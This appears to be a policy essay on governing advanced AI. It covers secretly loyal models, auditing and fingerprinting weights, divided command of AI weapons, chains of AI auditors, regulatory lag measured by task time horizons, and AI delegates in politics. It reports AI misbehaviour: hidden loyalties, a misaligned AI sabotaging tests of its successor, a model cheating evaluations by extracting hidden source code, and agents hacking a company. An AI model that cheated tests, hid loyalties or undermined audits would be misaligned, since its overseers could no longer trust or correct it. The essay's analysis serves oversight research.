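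Even full access to a model does not guarantee finding a secret loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that harmless-looking training data can pass on hidden traits, that models can recognise when they are being tested, and that an attacker inside the company could also corrupt the monitoring system. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, is more hopeful and argues that defenders have structural advantages, though he adds that work remains.

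Once a model has passed an audit, auditors can compute a digital fingerprint of its weights and store copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. If anyone alters the model, its fingerprint will no longer match. This is an easy and dependable way to detect tampering after the audit, but it cannot establish that the model was loyal when it passed.

### Shared access and independent suppliers

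The risk of a coup would be very high if one person had sole access to the strongest AI, but giving everyone access would include terrorists. Forethought recommends deciding case by case who gets access to each capability. Developers could share strategic advice widely, give hacking tools first to those who defend important systems, and keep weapons research secret but have several government bodies oversee it. Legislators from all the main parties should also learn what the strongest systems can do.

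Fisher goes further. He wants every member of Congress to have AI as strong as the executive's best, and Congress as a whole to have as much computing power as the executive. Congress's AI would monitor all of the executive AI's inputs, outputs and reasoning, minute by minute. If it found unconstitutional behaviour, Congress could quickly suspend payment for the executive's computing. He argues that AI works so fast that a month's delay could allow the equivalent of years of damage.

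Congress controls federal spending, so it could pass such a law without any new kind of power. But stopping payments would do little against a government that owned its data centres and had its own guards. A congressional majority could also threaten to shut down AI that the country needed for defence to win an unrelated argument. And an auditor that can see all of the executive's work would be a valuable target for foreign hackers.

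Buying from several suppliers protects against a fault in any one of them. An army that bought all its AI from one company would have no protection if that company's models were secretly loyal. With three suppliers, a dishonest one would control only part of the force, and the others' models could help expose it. The Pentagon already has some choice. In 2025, as Dillingham and colleagues note, it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading developers.

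The suppliers have to be independent at every level of the supply chain. If three weapons manufacturers used the same company's AI to design their robots, that company could compromise all three. Limiting each supplier to a minority of the weapons is not enough, because past coups have succeeded with a small part of the army while the rest did nothing. The remaining AI has to be built so that it can and would intervene in a coup attempt. If one developer gets far ahead of its rivals, the others may be unable to check its work, and a single national AI project would remove the rivals. Forethought therefore opposes such a project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

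### Five signatures

Governments can also divide command of autonomous weapons, and Forethought describes two ways to do this. Junior officers could each control a small group of weapons, so that a general would still have to persuade many people. Alternatively, each order to a large group of weapons could require approval from several senior officials, and a court could veto unlawful orders.

Suppose five officials must all approve any use of the strongest AI, and each would abuse that power with probability 0.1. If they are independent, the chance that all five would abuse it is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If one leader appoints all five and they do whatever he wants, the chance is close to 1 in 10, the same as if he commanded alone.

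Requiring more signatures also makes legitimate orders harder to give. The table assumes that each official is unreachable 5 per cent of the time and otherwise approves every legitimate order.

| Who must approve | Chance that enough would abuse the power | Chance that a legitimate order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 10% | 95% |
| Any three of five independent officials | 0.9% | 99.9% |
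| All five, independent | 0.001% | 77% |
| All five, loyal to one leader | About 10% | 77% |

An army could not accept a system that failed nearly a quarter of the time, so it would probably choose three out of five, or add an emergency override. An override that one person can use brings back most of the original danger.

Independence matters even more than the number of signatures. If there is even a 10 per cent chance that a leader has filled all five posts with loyalists, the overall chance of abuse rises to about 1 in 100, a thousand times higher than with five officials who are certainly independent. For reformers, how the officials are appointed and whether anyone can dismiss them therefore matter more than whether there are five or seven of them.

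### When the people who share command collude

In October 2026 the writer Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that shared command would not be enough. In his example, the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve orders to military AI. These officials could still form an oligarchy together. Workers and soldiers who believe in democracy would once have stopped them, but AI would have replaced both.

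Alexander adds that defenders must stop every would-be dictator, since only one has to succeed. A risk of 1 per cent a year would add up to about 40 per cent over fifty years. He considers requiring 51 per cent of voters to approve every military order with personal digital keys, but thinks it unlikely that anyone would do this. As he sees it, the remaining option is to align AI soldiers to democracy itself instead of to any person or group. He accepts that this would hand part of our control to AI. But democracies already depend on soldiers' beliefs, so he thinks relying on AI soldiers would be more final but not fundamentally different.

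Defenders of the separation of powers can reply that collusion is harder than Alexander suggests. A president and a Speaker often belong to rival parties and answer to different voters. They would also have reason to fear each other after a coup, since whichever of them gained control of the AI would no longer need the other. A constitution could also give many people, including opposition leaders and judges, the power to stop an order but not to give one. Every extra veto increases the number of people a conspiracy needs, but it also slows a legitimate defence. None of these arguments applies if one party has captured every office.

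The reply also works only if the branches can check each other's AI, and in the United States they currently cannot. Dillingham and colleagues point out that every institution able to evaluate the most advanced models is part of the executive. The executive has good reason to look for models that secretly favour their developers or a foreign state, but none to look for models that favour the president. It also has great influence over the developers through contracts, export licences for chips and competition law, so a company might bias its model without being asked. They propose a technical team under Congress, with legal authority to test the models that government uses.

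This would improve the odds, but it does not fully answer Alexander. Shared command already relies on weapons that refuse to act unless the right people have approved an order, and in that sense the AI must be aligned to a procedure. Alexander wants an AI that can also recognise when the people following the procedure are destroying democracy. A procedure is much easier to specify and test, but it fails if all the signatories conspire. An AI with broader loyalties might stop them, but it would have to decide when elected leaders had ceased to be legitimate, and it might decide wrongly after a close and disputed election.

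Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea" in a statement quoted in *Being Against Handoverism*. He argues that people should never trade legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency or security. A general power to refuse orders for the sake of democracy would give AI soldiers a veto over the government, even though they would not be governing in the ordinary sense. A short list of forbidden acts, such as firing on citizens or preventing the legislature from meeting, would limit that veto and still block the most obvious forms of a coup, though it would not stop a leader who avoided everything on the list.

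### Who writes the loyalty and who checks it

Before an AI can be aligned to democracy, someone has to define what democracy requires. A president could write obedience to the president into the definition, and a developer could leave out restrictions on developers. A legislature is a better author because it debates in public and includes the opposition, especially if the text needs more than a bare majority to pass. Citizens' assemblies could help choose the principles, as in Frazier's proposal for a People's AI Constitution Council, and the courts could settle disputes about what the text means.

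Agreeing on the text is the more familiar part of the task. A company then has to train the model to follow it, and everyone else has to establish that the training worked and that nobody added a hidden loyalty. Voters cannot do this by reading the text, just as they could not tell whether a soldier is a spy by reading his oath. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

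### Fisher's chain of AI auditors

Fisher expects that once AI works too fast for people to follow, only other AI will be able to inspect it thoroughly. AI auditors would examine the data and methods behind each new model, and AI inspectors working for Congress would watch the executive branch. If the auditors found nothing wrong, they would forget what they saw, to protect companies' trade secrets.

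This leaves the question of who audits the first auditor. If people receive an AI that they have no reason to trust, they cannot use its own assurances to establish that it is trustworthy. Fisher's answer, which he calls a trust relay, has three stages:

1. People audit an AI while other people are still responsible for building it, and while employees can notice wrongdoing and report it.
2. The AI that passes helps to audit its successor.
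3. Each trusted AI audits the next.

Any link in the chain could fail, and if each audit had a 98 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that all ten audits in a chain were sound would be about 82 per cent. Fisher therefore wants several companies to start separate chains and have their AI systems audit one another. If three chains were independent, the chance of all three failing within ten audits would be about 0.6 per cent. The real figure could be much higher, because companies use similar methods and their auditors may miss the same problems.

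If an auditor erases everything after approving a model, nobody can later find out whether it did the job properly. A sealed record that a court could open, or repeat audits by a rival's AI, would reduce this problem, though with some loss of secrecy. Outsiders would also have to confirm that the auditor in use was the one people had originally approved, and digital fingerprints would help them do so.

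Fisher wrote in 2025 that the chain has to begin before AI development is fully automated, and that this deadline might be very soon. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026 Anthropic's AI was writing more than 90 per cent of the code the company adopted. They also report that it led 26 per cent of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still set the general direction and decide whether to release a model, but leading companies expect to finish handing AI research over to AI between 2027 and 2028. A misaligned or secretly loyal AI that gained control of the research could then sabotage the tests of its successors.

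So the human-built starting point Fisher had in mind is already partly gone. People can still examine today's models and their training records, question the staff and compare one company's results with another's. These checks would be much harder to begin after those staff had left. Amodei, too, advises caution about using AI for alignment research, because people may not be able to trust its work. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, whose views *Being Against Handoverism* also discusses, hopes that AI monitoring can help people stay in control, but thinks the current path will not achieve this.

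Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power, but it gives good reasons to adopt them anyway. Many people who would take power if it were easy might not try if they had to dismantle protections first, and the attempt would warn others. Leaders who do not know which of them will have the best opportunity to seize power also have an interest in preventing anyone from doing so. These reasons are strongest if the safeguards impose little burden and are in place before anyone knows who would benefit from their removal.

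Divided command, independent inspectors and legislative control of the money resemble familiar constitutional reforms, but their success here depends on technical work that no constitution can guarantee. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may deal with open loyalties, but that hidden ones require technical solutions. A law can give Congress its own auditors, protect them from dismissal and force companies to open their records. But if the auditors' methods cannot detect a hidden loyalty, an order signed by five honest officials could still go to an AI army that secretly obeys someone else.

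## Whether institutions can change as fast as AI improves

Reforms that rely on human auditors have a deadline, because they are much harder to start once AI does the research. Lawmakers tend to miss such deadlines because a technology changes faster than the law that governs it, so the rules are either missing or written for an earlier version. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem, a term Gary Marchant and colleagues used in the title of a 2011 book on emerging technologies.

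In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why acting earlier is not a simple remedy. While a technology is new, a government can change its course easily but does not know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of cars, where an early British royal commission worried most about the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

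AI companies are becoming entrenched. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, even though the company warned in its filing that it might deploy models whose behaviour it could not adequately verify. Anyone whose pension fund holds the shares now has something to lose from strict regulation. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. By that standard, a trial period is better than the open release of a powerful model, which is hard to correct.

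### Measuring how fast AI improves

The most widely used measure of AI's progress is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR pays professionals to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI attempt each task several times, fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

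METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The time horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. About four months is therefore a reasonable working estimate of the doubling time, though it could easily be three or five.

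These numbers are less certain than they look. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake that had affected its results. Two months later, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

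An AI with an eight-hour horizon also can't necessarily do a day's work in an office. METR's tasks are self-contained, a computer can score most of them, and the people METR timed lacked the background knowledge that an employee has. An AI still fails some tasks shorter than its horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third. The original tasks covered only software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, such as self-driving, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons.

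### How much AI improves during a delay

Institutional lag is the time from recognising a problem to having an enforceable response to it. If the time horizon doubles every D months, then during a lag of L months it grows by a factor of

2^(L/D)

| Lag | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 16 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |
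| 24 months | 256 times | 64 times | 11 times |

The growth during the lag depends only on the ratio of the lag, L, to the doubling time, D. With a doubling every four months, a government that cuts its lag from 24 months to 12 reduces the growth from 64-fold to 8-fold. If it kept the 24-month lag, the growth would also be 8-fold if AI slowed to a doubling every eight months. Faster institutions and slower AI can therefore have the same effect in the formula, but they are not equally hard to achieve.

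Lawmakers can also make up for a slow legislature, up to a point, by writing rules that tolerate more change. If a rule stays adequate until horizons have grown F times, it lasts for D × log₂(F) months, where D is the doubling time in months. At four months per doubling, a rule that tolerates tenfold growth lasts about 13 months, and one that tolerates hundredfold growth lasts about 27.

D may now be shrinking. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published their findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They estimated that the company's index of its models' capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR thought AI's help with the research caused most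 of the acceleration.

If horizons had been doubling every four months and their growth then sped up in proportion to the index, they would grow about 52-fold during a 12-month lag instead of 8-fold. But the index depends on the method used to estimate it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, which would reduce the growth to about 18-fold. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

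In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani describe METR's own caveats. The gain may apply only to well-specified tasks, or Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. However, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, so AI's own contribution remains uncertain.

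Anthropic's staff told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the estimated doubling in the company's progress. Staff may have overestimated the gain, or they may still have had to wait for other things, such as experiments to finish. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found a more modest gain from a newer model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, but the study tested only one task.

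### Where the time goes

A government has to notice a new capability before it can respond. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) points out that the largest advances of 2025 were in coding agents, which most policymakers and journalists never use, while improvements to chatbots made little difference to the average user. Specialists can miss things too. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

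Outsiders can also see only what companies show them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but not against giving it to a regulator in confidence. For now, evaluators have access only at the companies' discretion and have far less independence than bank examiners, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes.

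Politicians who see the same evidence still have to agree on what to do, and companies that would lose from a rule have an incentive to prolong the argument. Elon Musk of xAI spent almost half a billion dollars on Republican candidates in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*. An American bill must pass both chambers of Congress and get the president's signature, or win a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. If it has not passed when the two-year Congress ends, it has to be reintroduced.

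A law also needs people to carry it out. Kornbluh puts the budget of the federal AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. Companies can outbid such an agency for staff and challenge its decisions in court. Even in Taiwan, where the government moved quickly against fraudulent advertisements, ten months passed between the law and the first fine.

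These delays add up. Suppose noticing takes 6 months, agreeing 6, legislating 12, staffing 6 and enforcing 6. The total is 36 months, in which time horizons that double every four months become 512 times longer. If parliament legislated in half the time, the total would fall to 30 months, and horizons would still become about 181 times longer. A country can save more time by running stages in parallel, for example by hiring inspectors while the legislature is still debating what they should inspect.

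### Laws and promises since 2021

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious AI law so far, and its timetable shows how long even a determined legislature can take.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law |
| December 2023 | Negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agree on its content |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force |
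| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses begin to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains power to enforce those duties |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems begin, after a postponement |

The European Commission wrote its proposal for the AI Act around particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. The power to enforce those rules came 64 months after the proposal. Even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow more than 500-fold in that period.

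*The 30-Day problem*, a student essay by Lorna Enow from Oxford, defends the EU's long deliberations because they produced rules on bias, transparency and accountability that hurried Chinese deployments lack. Deliberation did improve the law, since a law passed sooner would have left out general-purpose models. But this does not excuse the postponement of many high-risk duties, which were originally set for August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed to meet them were late.

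American states have moved faster, with narrower laws. California's governor vetoed a bill on the most powerful models in September 2024 and signed a lighter one a year later. New York followed in December 2025 with a law that takes effect in January 2027. The Cato Institute counts more than 1,000 AI bills in the last two state legislative sessions and complains that one state's law can become the rule for the whole country. This reach can reduce lag, because one state can act while Congress is stuck, but it also means that the voters of one state may set rules for people who cannot vote there.

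The federal government has acted fastest on measures that demand the least of companies. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provided for voluntary government access to the most advanced models. In September, about two months after OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face, leading companies signed a White House accord that Trump called "morally binding". The accord needed no vote in Congress, but companies face no legal penalty for breaking it.

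### What voters asked for in November 2026

The midterm elections gave the Democrats both chambers of Congress. The Business Times article argues that the result gives the incoming Congress a mandate for stronger AI oversight, and Kornbluh says that voters want government to step in. Several winning candidates had campaigned on the issue. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, wants an agency modelled on the FDA to evaluate advanced models before release.

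The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, interprets the same election differently. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, fewer than 1 per cent of voters named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Gallup found that voters ranked them tenth out of eleven issues. Yet 55 per cent of voters in Ohio and 57 per cent in Texas called them a crucial or major factor. These results are compatible, because most people can care about an issue that decides almost nobody's vote. They are good evidence that regulation would be popular, but not that voters would punish a politician for failing to deliver it.

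Voters approved local measures to restrict data centres in most places where they were on the ballot, although 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. Those votes were mainly about land, electricity and water, so they are little evidence of how people would want to regulate a dangerous model.

Elections let citizens correct a government that ignores them, but a two-year cycle is slow compared with AI progress. Trump has threatened to veto any AI bill he dislikes. If he blocked every serious bill until the next president takes office in January 2029, 26 months would have passed since the 2026 midterms. In that time, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 90-fold if it doubled every four months.

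### Whether task length is the right comparison

So far the comparison has been between laws and what AI can do in tests. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. From data released by Google and OpenAI, he calculates that AI completes real research tasks with 80 per cent reliability only if they take no more than about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would give institutions an extra 20 months if AI's performance at real work improved as quickly as its test scores. Naam argues that it improves much more slowly, which would give them longer.

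OpenAI's figures only partly support Naam. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October 2026 the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that the length of task they could manage at a low success rate more than doubled in seven months, though researchers may also have learned which tasks to give them. Naam's 80 per cent standard is appropriate when mistakes have serious consequences, but an AI that succeeds a third of the time is already useful when someone can easily check the result and try again.

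Progress is also uneven. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing some kinds of code. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added harder, more open-ended tasks, such as designing new tests of AI. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

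Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for patience in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a technology, building useful products with it, and the slow spread of those products through the economy. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, particularly where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or managers insist on caution. On this view, governments have decades to adapt because AI's effects depend on how fast people adopt it.

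This argument is strong when applied to citizens' loss of leverage, which depends on employers and officials replacing people throughout the economy. It is much weaker for dangers that need only one adopter, such as a group that wants to make a biological weapon. Kornbluh describes an exercise in which federal investigators pretended to be planning attacks. Four leading chatbots gave them usable plans for sabotaging the power grid and setting off a bomb, all in under 12 hours. The plans were not attacks, but the investigators got them without having to wait for AI to be widely adopted.

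AI companies are also unusually quick to adopt their own products. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of its models a day at list prices, 62 per cent more than a month earlier. If AI speeds up AI research, it can shorten D before most of the economy has changed. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore gives institutions more time to deal with unemployment than with the next, more capable model.

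A good legal reply to the lag formula is that many laws set a goal and need no rewriting when the technology changes. Courts did not need a new law of negligence for every new model of car. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley want to classify AI systems as products, so that people harmed by them could sue under existing rules on defective goods. Such laws can keep working even if AI becomes far more capable.

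Goal-setting laws save legislators time, but somebody still has to notice that a system falls short of the goal, prove it and make the company stop. Court cases may take years and usually begin after the harm. Compensation works well for a faulty brake, but no company could pay for an engineered pandemic, and the victims of a successful coup could not count on independent courts. Goal-setting laws are most useful for frequent, limited harms, from which courts can learn.

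### Ways to shorten the lag

A legislature can save time by delegating. Enow suggests that elected representatives set broad limits and let standing expert bodies make technical decisions within them, subject to audit. The EU's AI Act already gives the Commission a power of this kind. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation, and the Commission can change that amount without a new law. Enow also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under temporary rules that later inform permanent ones.

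Delegating power to agencies has become riskier in the United States. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has allowed presidents to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. A president could therefore take control of an agency with wide powers over AI, while companies could ask judges to narrow those powers. Congress could write detailed duties into the law instead, which are harder to misuse but become outdated sooner.

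Rules triggered by measured capabilities avoid part of this problem. The legislature decides in advance what a developer must do once a model can, for example, help an amateur make a virus. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed roughly this approach. Technical and security agencies would define levels of hazard and the safeguards required at each, as governments already do for laboratories that handle germs. The agencies would have six months to publish the standards, and horizons would grow about 2.8 times in that period.

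A trigger works only if the measurement behind it works. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test each model, and in May 2026 it listed three recent models that it had not yet measured. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. A company would surely dispute a legal duty that depended on such a choice.

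In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold the company had set for itself. The review appeared almost four months after the date of the models it assessed, about as long as horizons take to double. A law could reduce the problem by requiring the stricter safeguards whenever independent testers cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

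Standing citizens' assemblies would help a country agree on a response to AI faster, but they would not speed up legislation or enforcement. Organisers of a one-off assembly need months to get funding, choose members and prepare materials. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, which chooses topics and calls assemblies to study them. A similar body for AI could respond to a new capability within weeks, and its members would already understand the basics. However, members who served for years might grow closer to the experts and companies they dealt with than to the public.

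Expiry dates make it easier to pass a law before all the facts are known, because a mistake lasts only until the law expires. They also force legislators to reconsider it. But a company that dislikes a law with an expiry date only has to block its renewal, which is usually easier than getting a law repealed. Expiry dates don't restrain governments very well either. The US Congress attached them to many of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made most of those powers permanent in 2006. A compulsory review that leaves the law in force is safer for rules on companies, while an expiry date is better suited to emergency powers.

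### Kornbluh's deadlines

Kornbluh's proposal of November 2026 is mainly an attempt to make delay a disadvantage for those who now benefit from it. She wants Congress to write clear duties for companies into law and require them to prove to independent testers that a model is safe. An expert agency with its own funding would oversee the companies. The agency would have firm deadlines, and if it missed one, default rules written by Congress would take effect automatically.

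She takes the last idea from American law on hazardous waste. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards by fixed dates. If the agency missed a date, companies could no longer dispose of the waste on land. An industry normally gains when a regulator is late, but a strict default like this makes it want the regulator to finish on time. The EU did roughly the reverse when it delayed its duties for high-risk AI because the standards were late.

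Citizens and state attorneys general could also sue to enforce the rules, even if a president told the agency to do nothing. Kornbluh draws on bills already before Congress. One, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have government-assigned testers check models before release or wide use inside the company. Covering internal use is important because Anthropic's recent acceleration came with models that it had not released.

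The proposal addresses more causes of delay than any of the other measures, but it must first become law, which is the slowest stage. Congress must pass it, and Trump must sign it or have his veto overridden. A later Congress can also postpone a default before it takes effect, and the stricter the default, the harder companies will lobby for postponement. A default that bans an entire class of models might frighten nobody because it looks impossible to carry out. A moderate one, such as keeping the last approved model on sale but blocking its successor, would be more believable.

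Some improvements do not have to wait for Congress. States can pass reporting rules, and governments can train inspectors before they have full powers. OpenAI says the law should require companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Such a rule would make problems quicker to notice, and it is easier to pass than a licensing system because it forbids nothing.

### When speed costs oversight

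Some delay is waste, such as an unfilled post or a report that waits months for a signature, but other delay helps people find mistakes. A public consultation gives opponents time to read a proposal, and an appeal gives a judge time to disagree with an official. Enow calls the choice between speed and democracy false, which is true of wasteful delay but too optimistic about delay that helps people find mistakes.

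Enow's main example is the Pentagon's January 2026 requirement that its forces deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. She stresses that existing law and congressional oversight still apply. But METR needs one to two weeks just to measure a model's time horizon, and searching its weights and training data for a hidden loyalty is much harder. A fixed 30 days leaves little time for that search, and officials who find something suspicious on day 29 will be under pressure to let it pass. Enow also points out that autocracies have made mistakes by acting quickly, as when errors in China's Covid-tracking apps led officials to confine people who posed no risk.

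A government can safely skip more checks when it can undo the decision. If an agency wrongly delays a model for a month, the developer loses a month's sales, but if it wrongly allows the open release of a dangerous model, nobody can recall it. Governments should therefore be able to stop an AI project faster than they can approve one, and the slowest process should be the one for giving themselves new powers to use AI on their own citizens.

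An emergency power to halt a project would need its own check. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain threat after the company refused its contract terms, which shows how an executive branch might use such a power against a firm that had displeased it. The law could make every halt lapse after 60 days unless a court confirmed it, and require the agency to publish its reasons. The agency could still act within hours, but 60 days without sales could ruin a small developer that had done nothing wrong.

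## Giving AI systems a part in governing

Deadlines, expiry dates and standing assemblies all leave people reading, arguing and voting at human speed. A more radical answer is to let AI do some of the governing. Proposals range from chatbots that explain a ballot paper to an AI that holds office. Proposals that transfer more power to AI save more time, but they also make it harder for people to notice and undo mistakes.

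### Advice to voters and legislators

*Building Political Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay by a political economist, compares AI with the printing press. Printing made information easier to obtain, and AI could do the same for analysis. The essay uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens and their representatives understand trade-offs and contest power, not a machine that settles politics for them. It cites Snyder and Strömberg's finding that more intensive newspaper coverage in the United States led to better-informed voters, less partisan voting and harder-working legislators. AI that answered every voter's questions might do more, provided its answers were good.

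One research group found that AI models in Japan advised left-wing voters to support the Japanese Communist Party, apparently because the models could read plenty of material on the party's website but very little from newspapers or other parties. This happened without anyone hacking the models. Deals between AI companies and news publishers could fix this particular fault, but voters who get such advice can't easily tell that it rests on one party's website.

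Courts have already had to decide how much weight to give a machine's advice. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, discusses a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult it when sentencing, but required warnings about its limitations and did not let the score determine the sentence. The developer kept the program's workings secret, and later research found it no more accurate than untrained volunteers given minimal information. Rost argues that advice remains advice only while the person receiving it can form an independent judgement. A judge can do that with a risk score, but a legislator with one evening to read an AI's analysis of a tax code probably can't.

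### Drafting and reviewing rules

AI already helps write laws. A member of Congress reportedly found Claude, Anthropic's model, invaluable for outlining legislation. Schneier, who fears that AI will find loopholes for the rich, suggests using the same ability to find them before a bill passes and to expose clauses that quietly benefit one person or group. This is among the safest uses of AI in government, because people can check a loophole without trusting the system that found it. Loopholes it left out are harder to spot, so an opposition party should run its own search with a different company's model.

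Using AI to draft bills saves less time than it seems to. Even if AI writes a bill in an afternoon, legislators still have to read it, bargain over it and vote. If a bill takes a year to pass, AI would have to take over the bargaining and voting as well to save most of that year.

### What a personal delegate would do

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving each citizen an AI agent that reads every bill and votes as its owner would, because citizens lack the time to study every law themselves. César Hidalgo made a similar proposal in a 2018 TED talk, and Schneier has imagined an AI in everyone's pocket that votes thousands of times a day. Scott Alexander also likes the idea. He argues that human representatives may be corrupt or out of touch, while voters who decide directly may miss what an interest group has hidden at the bottom of a ballot measure, which an AI delegate could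 read in full.

An AI system would first have to learn what its owner values. Alexander suggests that people write essays, fill in a questionnaire, or name a favourite pundit and list their disagreements. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is difficult. Someone who puts work before family may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and the choice alone doesn't show which. Written principles can be too vague, or little more than slogans. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which record what people care about and why, and keep this separate from impulses and passing fashions. It also proposes aligning AI and institutions with people's values at the same time, which it calls full-stack alignment, because an AI that faithfully serves a company can still harm everyone else.

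The delegate then has to apply those values to new questions. Suppose a woman has opposed a motorway and her delegate must now vote on a railway. It should probably vote no if she disliked the noise, but yes if she was worried about exhaust fumes. A record of her past choices does not contain her reason. A thick model would, but Edelman and colleagues describe such models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. She may also have no opinion about railways yet, and might form one only after talking to her neighbours, so the delegate would have to guess what she would come to think.

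AI delegates would also need to bargain. Suppose two delegates must both agree before anything passes. A bus route would benefit one owner by 10 points and harm the other by 3, while a library would do the reverse. Each project fails alone, but if the delegates approve both, each owner gains 7 points. To find this deal, the delegates need to know how strongly their owners feel, and a delegate that exaggerates could demand more in return. Edelman and colleagues hope that exchanging reasons will help. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, the rankings look like a difference in taste, but the groups can debate the reasons behind them and perhaps reconcile them. But in an experiment described in *Building Political Superintelligence*, AI agents with different goals tried to govern themselves and did almost nothing of substance, while their constitution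 grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000.

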